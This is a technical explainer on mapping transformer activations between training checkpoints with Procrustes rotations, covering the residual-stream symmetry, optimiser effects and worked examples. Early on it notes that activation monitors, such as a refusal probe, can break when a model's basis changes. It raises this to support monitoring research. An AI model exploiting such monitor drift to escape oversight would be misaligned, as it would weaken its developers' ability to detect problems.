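# Aligning activation spaces between training checkpoints with Procrustes maps and model stitching

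## Why can the activations of two checkpoints not be compared directly?

A network can hold the same information in different coordinates, and these coordinates may change between *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model's weights from different points in training. Activation-space alignment methods therefore match the internal vectors of one network to those of another, often using two checkpoints of the same model. One method fits a rotation, called a Procrustes map, that brings one checkpoint's vectors as close as possible to the other's. Another, model stitching, feeds the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the other's upper layers and measures how well the combined network performs.

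Researchers compare checkpoints to learn whether a representation they found early in training is still there later. Suppose that halfway through training they find a signal inside a language model that rises whenever the model is about to refuse a request. The finished model still refuses, but it may be using the old signal, or further training may have replaced that signal with a different computation that produces the same refusals. Behaviour alone does not show which happened. This also matters in practice because developers use such signals to monitor models, and Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that a monitor built on one version of a model can become unreliable after an update.

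The vectors being compared usually come from the *residual stream*. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as reading from this running vector and writing to it. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a matrix on the way in, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the vector. The width $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

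Recording the stream at one layer for $n$ tokens gives an *activation matrix* $X$, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A *direction* is a vector in the same space, usually of length one, and the dot product of an activation with it measures how far the activation points that way. Three common tools rest on directions:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. It takes the dot product with a learned direction and compares the result with a threshold.
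- A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a learned dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries.

A probe or steering vector is a list of numbers in the coordinates of one particular checkpoint. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives an example in which coordinate 17 in one checkpoint is minus coordinate 203 in another, yet both compute exactly the same function. Copying a probe or steering vector from the first to the second then makes no sense until someone has worked out how the coordinates correspond.

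### Rotating a network without changing its outputs

Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the residual stream has no *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture does not make any one set of coordinate axes special. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it, and have the same model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved a precise version as a step towards compressing models. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, restate it for the layout that most current transformers use, in which each layer normalises the stream before reading it. With biases left out, such a layer computes

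$$X_{\ell} = X_{\ell-1} + \sigma\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X_{\ell-1})\,W_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for all the matrices that read from the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ for the matrix that writes back to it, and $\sigma$ for the non-linear operation in between, either attention or a feed-forward network. An embedding matrix $W_{\text{embd}}$ produces the first $X$. After a final normalisation, an output matrix $W_{\text{head}}$ converts the last $X$ into a score for every possible next token (the logits).

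RMSNorm divides each row by its root mean square, so that $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. Now take an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a rotation or reflection and satisfies $QQ^\top = Q^\top Q = I$. It preserves length, because $\lVert xQ\rVert^2 = xQQ^\top x^\top = xx^\top = \lVert x\rVert^2$. The denominator of RMSNorm is therefore the same before and after rotation, and

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{xQ}{\lVert x\rVert} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q.$$

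Normalising and rotating give the same result in either order. We can build the rotated twin of a network by changing its weights.

| Weights | Relation to the stream | Original | Rotated twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | writes | $W_{\text{embd}}$ | $W_{\text{embd}}\,Q$ |
| Input matrices of every layer | read | $W_{\text{in}}$ | $Q^\top W_{\text{in}}$ |
| Output matrices of every layer | write | $W_{\text{out}}$ | $W_{\text{out}}\,Q$ |
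| Output matrix of the model | reads | $W_{\text{head}}$ | $Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$ |

A token passing through the twin goes through these steps:

1. The embedding produces $XQ$ where the original produced $X$.
2. Normalisation gives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,Q$.
3. The layer reads $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,Q\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(X)\,W_{\text{in}}$. The two rotations cancel, so everything inside the layer (attention patterns, neuron activations) has the same value as in the original.
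4. The layer writes $ZQ$ where the original wrote $Z$, and the sum is $XQ + ZQ = (X+Z)\,Q$. The next layer starts from the same situation as this one.
5. After the last layer, $Q^\top$ in the output matrix cancels the final $Q$, and the logits are identical.

Any biases that a layer adds to the stream rotate with it, and nothing else changes. The two networks produce the same output for every input, and so have the same loss on every dataset, but their activation matrices are $X$ and $XQ$. These matrices can differ in many ways, since a rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a stream of width 4,096.

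The algebra holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter model with a plain RMSNorm and then multiplied a random rotation into all its weights. The loss, about 3.02 nats, rose very slightly on average, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The paper also found that trained models favour some axes, probably because of the Adam optimiser, so training may not use all the freedom that the architecture allows.

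*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) sorts a transformer's components by the changes of coordinates that leave their function intact. The neurons of a feed-forward layer with an activation function such as GELU, which acts on each neuron separately, can only be reordered. The product of the query and key matrices in an attention head allows any invertible map between the two factors. RMSNorm falls between these two cases and allows rotations and reflections. Comparing individual neurons is therefore a smaller problem than comparing residual streams.

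### Learned gains and LayerNorm

The derivation uses RMSNorm without learned scaling. Real models usually multiply each coordinate afterwards by a learned number, its *gain*, so the layer computes $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_{\text{in}}$. Gains do not commute with rotations. For example, with gains $(2, 1)$ and a rotation that takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, applying the gains first takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, while rotating first takes it to $(0, 1)$.

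Folding the gains into the next matrix before rotating fixes this. Replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W'_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_{\text{in}}$ and setting all the gains to one leaves the function unchanged. The normalisation then has no gains to interfere with the rotation, which can be cancelled by using $Q^\top W'_{\text{in}}$ as the next matrix. Methods that rotate language models to run them at low numerical precision, such as *QuaRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026), routinely fold the gains this way.

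Sweeney found that if the gains of an RMSNorm model are left in place, and those of every pair of coordinates differ at one or more normalisations, the model's only exact symmetries are signed permutations, which swap axes and flip their signs. Five public checkpoints met this condition. A training run could still arrive at a general rotation, because an equivalent rotated model with all its gains equal to one is also a valid setting of the same architecture's weights.

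Normalisation gains cannot be folded into a matrix if the model normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the residual stream, because no matrix comes between the gains and the addition. Unless those gains are all equal, a general rotation of the stream then changes the model's outputs.

Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts from each activation the average of its own coordinates. This subtraction is multiplication by the fixed matrix $M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. $M$ removes the part of the activation that lies along $\mathbf{1}$, so it commutes with a rotation only if the rotation maps the line through $\mathbf{1}$ to itself. To remove this restriction, Ashkboos and colleagues replace $W_{\text{embd}}$ by $W_{\text{embd}}M$ and each $W_{\text{out}}$ by $W_{\text{out}}M$. Every vector entering the stream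 then already has mean zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction has no effect. The gains go into the following matrix as before, and LayerNorm's learned offset can go into the following bias, leaving an RMSNorm with no learned parameters.

LayerNorm removes the component of each activation along $\mathbf{1}$ before every layer uses it, so two checkpoints can differ by any amount in that component and still compute the same function. Subtracting the mean of its coordinates from each recorded activation before the comparison removes this difference.

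Skipping these preparations can matter much more in a trained model than in an untrained one. Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in a transformer of about a million parameters, applied a shared rotation, and saw only a very small change in the predicted token probabilities. But their network was freshly initialised, which made the test easy because gains conventionally start at one. Sweeney checked trained models. Flipping signs independently on GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved the logits by 105.8, whereas relabelling the axes in a way the architecture permits moved them by at most 0.000128 across seven models.

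### One rotation for the whole network

Step 4 of the derivation holds only if the embedding, all the layers and the output matrix share a single rotation $Q$. Each layer adds its output to the stream it receives, and the sum is a rotated copy of the original only if both terms are rotated by the same $Q$. The next layer adds its own output to that sum, so the same restriction applies at every layer.

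Ashkboos and colleagues needed to get around this restriction. Their method deletes the directions in which activations vary least, and those directions differed from layer to layer, so each layer needed its own rotation $Q_\ell$. To keep the outputs unchanged, they had to insert an additional matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$, into the path that carries the residual stream past each layer. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, add such a matrix for the same reason. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix on that path, and training cannot create one. Gong and colleagues also tested rotations without this matrix in a small network. A shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, but an independent random rotation for each weight matrix shifted them significantly.

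If one checkpoint is an exact change of basis of the other, the same rotation must relate their activations at every layer. Researchers can test this by fitting a rotation at each layer separately. If the rotations for layers 5 and 20 clearly differ, for example, that is evidence that something besides the basis has changed. The comparison only works for directions along which the activations vary, because the data cannot determine where a rotation should send the others.

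### Rescaling the stream

Length is also partly arbitrary. Multiply the embedding and every output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, together with any biases added to the stream, by the same positive constant $c$. Every activation becomes $cX$, and

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(cx) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{cx}{c\,\lVert x\rVert} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x),$$

so each layer reads exactly what it read before. The matrices that read need no correction at all. In code, RMSNorm usually adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Rotations do not disturb that constant, but rescaling is exact only if it grows by $c^2$, a difference too small to notice unless the activations are themselves tiny.

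With a bare RMSNorm, the next layer can undo a linear change of coordinates for arbitrary activations only if the change is a rotation, a uniform rescaling, or a combination of the two. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ is applied to the residual stream and the next layer applies $A^{-1}$ after the normalisation. The layer then receives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$ multiplied by $\lVert x\rVert/\lVert xA\rVert$. This factor is the same for every $x$ only if $A$ stretches all vectors equally, which makes $A$ a constant times an orthogonal matrix. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah wrote more loosely that any full-rank linear transformation would do. That is true of the matrices that read from and write to the stream, but not when RMSNorm is applied between them.

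If the residual stream is rescaled by a factor $c$, a probe trained on the original stream still has the correct direction but needs a new threshold. At $c = 2$, the probe's dot product with each activation doubles, and a steering vector of unchanged length has half as much effect relative to the rest of the stream.

### A feature in two dimensions

Take a stream with only two coordinates. At the first checkpoint, feature A (say, "the request is harmful") lies along $(1, 0)$ and feature B (say, "the text is in French") along $(0, 1)$. The second checkpoint is a rotated twin of the first, with

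$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Feature A now lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and feature B along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A researcher trained a probe for A on the first checkpoint. It has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.7, and it reads 1 whenever A is present at full strength. On the second checkpoint the unchanged probe reads

$$(0.6,\ 0.8)\cdot(1,\ 0) = 0.6,$$

which falls below the threshold, so the probe misses the feature. The next layer of the network misses nothing. Its reading weights turned with the stream, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, as before.

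The old probe can also give a negative reading for a feature that is fully present. When the request is harmful and also in French, the activation at the second checkpoint is $(1, 1)\,Q = (-0.2,\ 1.4)$, so the probe outputs $-0.2$. Steering with the old direction also goes wrong, since adding $(1, 0)$ at the second checkpoint raises A by only 0.6 and lowers B by 0.8. Multiplying the direction by $Q$ fixes both problems, because it turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.6, 0.8)$ and restores the original behaviour exactly. The directions in an SAE need to be multiplied by $Q$ too.

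A random rotation changes a direction far more in high dimensions than in two. In $d$ dimensions, the overlap between a direction and its rotated version is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096, so an unchanged probe picks up almost none of its original signal. Separately trained models can differ this much. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed. After two of them were aligned by the directions from which they produce their outputs, the frames in which they represented concepts were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be, although the models performed equally well. Checkpoints from a single run share a starting point, which may keep their frames much closer together, so how far training moves the basis needs to be measured.

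A reading of 0.6 from the old probe is therefore ambiguous. It could also come from a second checkpoint whose axes never moved and in which feature A has faded to $(0.6, 0)$. In that case the next layer receives a weaker signal, and the function may well have changed. In this simple case, we can distinguish the two situations by the length of the activation vector, because a rotation preserves every length and angle. The rotated vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ still has length 1, while $(0.6, 0)$ has length 0.6. Rotating a whole activation matrix $X$ by $Q$ likewise preserves the dot products between tokens, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XX^\top$. If these dot products differ between two checkpoints, and rescaling does not account for the difference, no rotation will map one checkpoint's activations exactly onto the other's.

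## Does training itself rotate the basis?

The architecture allows any rotation of the residual stream, but training need not rotate it. Oskin found good evidence of this freedom by inserting 13 different fixed rotations into the stream across 25 training runs, which reached the same quality. Oskin's models trained from different seeds represented concepts in unrelated bases, but they had also started from unrelated random weights. Two checkpoints of one run share a starting point and are separated only by small weight updates, so their bases can differ only if those updates rotate the stream.

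### Gradients have no component along a rotation

Plain gradient descent never directly rotates the residual stream. This claim comes from a short derivation based on the stream's rotational symmetry, not from measurements of a training run.

Take an antisymmetric matrix $A$, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. For a small number $s$, the matrix $I + sA$ is a small rotation, and every small rotation has this form. Rotating the network this way changes each writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $s\,W_{\text{out}}A$ and each reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $-s\,A\,W_{\text{in}}$. Divide these changes by $s$ and collect them, over all the weights $\theta$, into one long vector $\xi_A(\theta)$. This is the direction in weight space that corresponds to a pure change of basis. The loss $\ell$ on any training example stays constant along it, so its slope there is zero:

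$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \xi_A(\theta)\rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every antisymmetric } A.$$

The brackets denote the sum of entrywise products. A minibatch gradient averages single-example gradients, so it also has no component along a change of basis. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights in proportion to $\theta$, has no such component because a rotation preserves the length of $\theta$ and so moves it perpendicular to $\theta$.

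Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, prove the same orthogonality for continuous symmetries of the loss in general. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show the converse, that if a smooth family of transformations always moves the weights at right angles to every single-example gradient, it leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset.

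### A net rotation can still build up

A system can end up rotated even if its motion has no rotational component at any instant. A falling cat, for example, turns over in mid-air by changing shape, although its total angular momentum stays zero. If we treat each row of the writing matrices and each column of the reading matrices as a particle of unit mass in the $d$-dimensional stream, the equation above requires their angular momenta to sum to zero as well. Zhao and colleagues also derive this cancellation between layers.

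For example, take two weight vectors of length 1 in a two-dimensional stream. A vector's angular momentum is its squared length times its rate of turning.

1. The first vector turns 50 degrees anticlockwise and the second 50 degrees clockwise. Their angular momenta cancel.
2. The first vector grows to length 2 without turning.
3. The vectors return to their original angle from each other. The first now counts four times as much, so it turns back by only 20 degrees while the second turns by 80.
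4. The first vector shrinks back to length 1.

Both vectors have their original lengths and the original angle between them, but the pair has rotated 30 degrees anticlockwise. The total angular momentum was zero throughout.

A conserved quantity could rule out rotation during training. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) links a network's symmetries to quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For instance, when one layer can grow by a factor that the next layer undoes, the difference between the squared sizes of their weights may stay fixed throughout training. But rotations give no such quantity. In Nguyen and Montúfar's example, a two-layer linear network with $2\times 2$ matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three conservation laws, because the rotation adds none. A conserved quantity for the rotation would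 need the rotation direction as its gradient, so it would rise throughout a full turn yet end at its starting value, which is impossible.

Gradient flow on one fixed loss cannot complete the loop in the example, because the loss keeps falling and a rotated copy of an earlier network would have the same loss as that earlier network. Any rotation that builds up therefore comes with a change in what the network computes. Minibatch training is less restricted because each minibatch has its own loss. This argument doesn't determine how large the net rotation is in practice, which later sections address with measurements.

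### Finite steps and learned gains

Real training takes finite steps, and *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) points out that these break the conservation laws of gradient flow. The argument about rotations survives better. As *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes, each discrete update is still orthogonal to the symmetry direction at the weights where it begins. For a rotation this remains true along the whole step $\Delta$, because $\xi_A(\theta)$ is linear in $\theta$:

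$$\langle \Delta,\ \xi_A(\theta + s\Delta)\rangle = \langle \Delta,\ \xi_A(\theta)\rangle + s\,\langle \Delta,\ \xi_A(\Delta)\rangle = 0.$$

The last term is zero for the same reason as with weight decay. Similar algebra applies to ordinary momentum if its running average starts at zero. Finite steps do change the path, however, and so change the net rotation at the end. The cancellation also requires a single learning rate, so it fails if the embedding has a different rate from the layers.

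Once training has made the per-channel normalisation gains unequal, a general rotation of the activations is no longer a symmetry of the loss, so the gradient can have a component along that rotation.

### Adam depends on the axes

Most language models train with Adam or a close variant of it. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient for each weight $i$ and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and then updates

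$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Dividing each coordinate by its own gradient scale changes the direction of the step. On the first step, with Adam's usual correction for starting its averages at zero, every weight moves by about $\eta$ whatever the size of its gradient.

Adam can rotate weights even when the loss doesn't depend on their direction. Suppose the loss depends only on the length of a weight vector, which is currently $(0.8, 0.6)$ and too long. The gradient points along the vector, so gradient descent shortens it without turning it. Adam with $\eta = 0.2$ subtracts 0.2 from both coordinates, giving $(0.6, 0.4)$, which turns the vector by about 3 degrees towards the first axis.

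Unlike Adam, gradient descent is *rotation equivariant*, meaning that if the loss and the starting weights rotate together, the whole training path rotates with them. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows minibatch gradients, in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. Rotating the loss and weights also rotates the gradient, so each step rotates too. Adam squares and divides coordinate by coordinate, so its update commutes with signed permutations but not with rotations in general.

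Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the consequence in matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a hidden matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix was $40\times 40$ with rank 3, and the model was a product $UV^\top$. There were so few measurements that infinitely many matrices fitted them, so the final matrix depended on the optimiser's path. Replacing the starting factors with $UQ$ and $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation, leaves the product unchanged. Singh did this on twelve problem instances, with four random dense rotations each, keeping the data and the original starting point fixed. The table gives the change in the final fitted matrix, relative to its size.

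| Optimiser | Signed permutation | Dense rotation | No rotation, noise of $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | below $10^{-15}$ | 0.332 | about $4\times 10^{-7}$ |
| Gradient descent | below $10^{-15}$ | below $10^{-15}$ | about $3\times 10^{-9}$ |
| Adam with one shared scale | below $10^{-15}$ | below $10^{-15}$ | about $7\times 10^{-9}$ |

A dense rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third but changed gradient descent's only by rounding error. The signed permutations moved the starting weights as far as the dense rotations, so distance was not the cause. Replacing Adam's separate scales with one shared scale removed the effect. Every run fitted the measurements, and runs from rotated starts recovered the hidden matrix about as well on average as runs from unrotated ones.

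The same dependence appears inside attention. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but one copy had each head's query and key matrices rotated together. Both copies saw the same data in the same order. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end the products of their query and key matrices, which the rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56%. Under SGD, they diverged only by rounding error.

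Sharing some training first makes the copies more compatible without making them identical. Singh trained a character-level language model for varying numbers of steps, copied it, rotated the query and key matrices in one copy, and trained both copies for 1,500 more steps. Averaging their weights after a Procrustes alignment of each head raised the loss by 0.035 to 0.048 nats with no shared training, by 0.002 to 0.003 nats after 100 shared steps, and not at all after 300. The query-key products of the copies with 300 shared steps still differed by 28%, so two networks can have learned different attention weights and still be averaged after alignment without raising the loss.

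These experiments compare runs that began in different bases. They establish that Adam treats the axes as special, but they do not measure how far it turns the residual stream within one run. Equivariance alone does not prevent turning either. Singh shows that Muon, a newer optimiser that makes all the singular values of an update equal, is equivariant. But Muon rescales each matrix separately, which can disrupt the cancellation between matrices.

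### Training with rotated parameters

Larger networks show the same sensitivity to the axes. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by rotating each gradient, letting Adam compute its update in the rotated coordinates, and rotating the update back. One random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed training by 16%. The same test slowed a small vision transformer by 96% but barely slowed ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) found that Adam on a rotated GPT-2 loss did even worse than a variant with a single shared scale. In a simpler test with 1,000 variables, the loss after 100 steps of Adam rose steadily with the size of the rotation, from 0.00002 to 0.00254.

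Such global rotations mix weights from different layers, so they are far more disruptive than a change of basis in the residual stream. Maes and colleagues also tried milder rotations, which are closer to such a change. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron, as a rotated stream does in the reading matrices, did no significant harm, but mixing the weights that leave the same neuron, as in the writing matrices, slowed training somewhat.

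The axes along which Adam scales its updates can also affect what a network learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer classifier on two-dimensional data. Rotating the data by less than six degrees changed the boundary learned with Adam from a curve to a straight line. The problem is deliberately simple, and the result doesn't show how often a language model would be this sensitive.

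### Outlier coordinates in trained models

If training had no preferred axes, a typical feature would spread over all $d$ coordinates of the residual stream, contributing about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each. Activations in trained transformers are often less evenly spread. Tim Dettmers had reported *outlier coordinates* with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated these in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a model with a stream of width 1,280, they found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates whose values sometimes exceeded 6 in magnitude.

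To detect special axes without choosing a cutoff, they used *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's activation $x$, with $\bar{x}$ the average of its coordinates, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

Randomly oriented features give coordinates that look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. A high value therefore reveals special axes, although a value of 3 does not rule them out.

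Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm with one gain for all coordinates did not remove the outliers. Rounding error was unlikely to be the cause, since rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that the layers shared one basis and the stream had another. The heavy tails appeared in the layers' basis but not in the stream's. When every read and write had its own random rotation, the tails almost vanished. Both models trained as well as the original, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training and unnecessary for the model's performance.

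That left Adam as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues called this provisional. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed near that value throughout training with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a small model, but how it aligns features with the axes is still unexplained.

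A Procrustes fit does not account for this, because it treats every rotation as equally plausible in advance. For two checkpoints of an Adam run, leaving the activations unrotated is a natural baseline that the fitted rotation should have to improve on. Outliers can also dominate the fit. In a stream of width 1,280, a single coordinate 20 times larger than the rest accounts for about a quarter of the squared length, so a map that matches a few outliers can have a low error even if it aligns most other directions poorly.

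The outliers also help detect rotation. A random rotation of the whole stream would spread them over all the coordinates, so finding them on the same coordinates at both checkpoints is evidence against a large rotation of those directions. The many ordinary coordinates could still have rotated among themselves.

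## How is the best map between two checkpoints computed?

The rotation that best relates two sets of activations has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the activation matrix of an early checkpoint at some layer, and $Y$ that of a later checkpoint at the same layer, for the same tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimises

$$\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $XR - Y$. Procrustes was a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits the solution to Peter Schönemann in 1966.

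Researchers have long used Procrustes alignment on word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. In 2016 Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky aligned embeddings trained on text from different decades, and treated any difference left in a word's vector after the rotation as a change in the word's meaning. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that Smith and colleagues preferred the method to canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for word embeddings. With checkpoints, too, the error left after the best rotation is the part of the change that a new basis cannot explain.

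### The Procrustes solution

The computation has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both checkpoints and record the activations, so that row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ belong to the same token in the same context.
2. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the tokens.
3. Form the $d\times d$ matrix $M = X^\top Y$. Its entry $(i, j)$ is large when coordinate $i$ of the early checkpoint and coordinate $j$ of the later one rise and fall together.
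4. Compute the singular value decomposition $M = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal, with entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$.
5. Set $R = UV^\top$.

The centring in step 2 subtracts the mean over tokens, whereas LayerNorm subtracts the mean over the coordinates of one token, so models with LayerNorm still need the separate preparation described earlier. Since $M$ is a sum over tokens, a program can compute it batch by batch without storing all the activations.

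To see why this works, expand the squared error. A rotation leaves the size of $X$ unchanged, so

$$\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M).$$

Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$ as large as possible. Substituting the decomposition of $M$ gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U S V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(ZS) = \sum_i z_{ii}\,s_i, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U.$$

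$Z$ is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore at most $\sum_i s_i$, and it reaches that value when $Z = I$, which means $R = UV^\top$. The smallest possible error is

$$\lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i s_i.$$

The best orthogonal matrix is unique if all the singular values are positive. If some are zero, several matrices fit equally well, because the data do not determine where the corresponding directions should go.

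Because centring removes the average activations $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ from the fit, they can also be used to check it. If the later checkpoint is an exact change of basis of the earlier one, $R$ must map $\mu_X$ to $\mu_Y$. A large gap between $\mu_X R$ and $\mu_Y$ is therefore evidence of some other change, provided that the averages lie in directions along which the activations vary.

### An example by hand

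Take four tokens in a two-dimensional stream, and let $Y$ be $X$ turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns already average zero. Multiplying gives

$$M = X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

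The first factor is $U$, which is the identity, and the last is $V^\top$. So $R = UV^\top$ equals the last factor, the 90-degree turn that takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$. Both activation matrices have squared size 10 and the singular values sum to 10, so the error is $10 + 10 - 2\times 10 = 0$.

Suppose training also strengthened the second feature, stretching its axis threefold before the turn. The second and fourth rows of $Y$ become $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, and the squared size of $Y$ rises to 26. The singular values are now 8 and 6. The best rotation is unchanged, but its error is $10 + 26 - 2\times 14 = 8$.

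Researchers usually report this error as *explained variance*, which is $1 - \lVert XR - Y\rVert^2/\lVert Y\rVert^2$ for centred data. The table compares several maps on the stretched example.

| Map from $X$ to $Y$ | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| None ($X$ left as it is) | 36 | −38% |
| Rotation | 8 | 69% |
| Rotation and one overall scale | 6.4 | 75% |
| Rotation plus a rank-one correction | 0 | 100% |
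| Any linear map | 0 | 100% |

The rotation explains all the variance of the unstretched feature but only 56% of the variance of the stretched one. This difference is not visible in the average, so someone who cares about one feature should compute the explained variance along that feature's direction as well as overall.

### Scaling, reflections and unequal widths

RMSNorm cancels a uniform rescaling of the stream, so it is reasonable to allow one in the fit. Crosilla credits this extension to Schönemann and Carroll in 1970. The best rotation stays the same, and minimising $\lVert cXR - Y\rVert^2$ over the scale $c$ gives

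$$c = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\lVert X\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert Y\rVert^2 - \frac{(\sum_i s_i)^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}.$$

In the stretched example, $c = 14/10 = 1.4$ and the error is $26 - 196/10 = 6.4$. This scale brings the stretched feature closer to its target but makes the unstretched feature 40% too large, although the rotation alone had matched it perfectly.

Dividing each centred matrix by its own size before the fit makes the score the same in both directions. Ding and colleagues do this, so their squared distance is $2 - 2\sum_i s_i$, which lies between 0 and 2. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so it is a true distance among many checkpoints. Williams and colleagues developed a broader family of these *shape metrics* in 2021, as McCann (2026) mentions in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

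$R = UV^\top$ may include a reflection, in which case its determinant is −1. The symmetry of the residual stream includes reflections, so there is usually no reason to exclude them. If an application needs a pure rotation, flipping the sign of the last column of $U$ gives the best one and raises the squared error by $4s_d$. When $s_d$ is close to zero, whether the fit is a rotation or a reflection depends on noise, so the determinant is almost uninformative.

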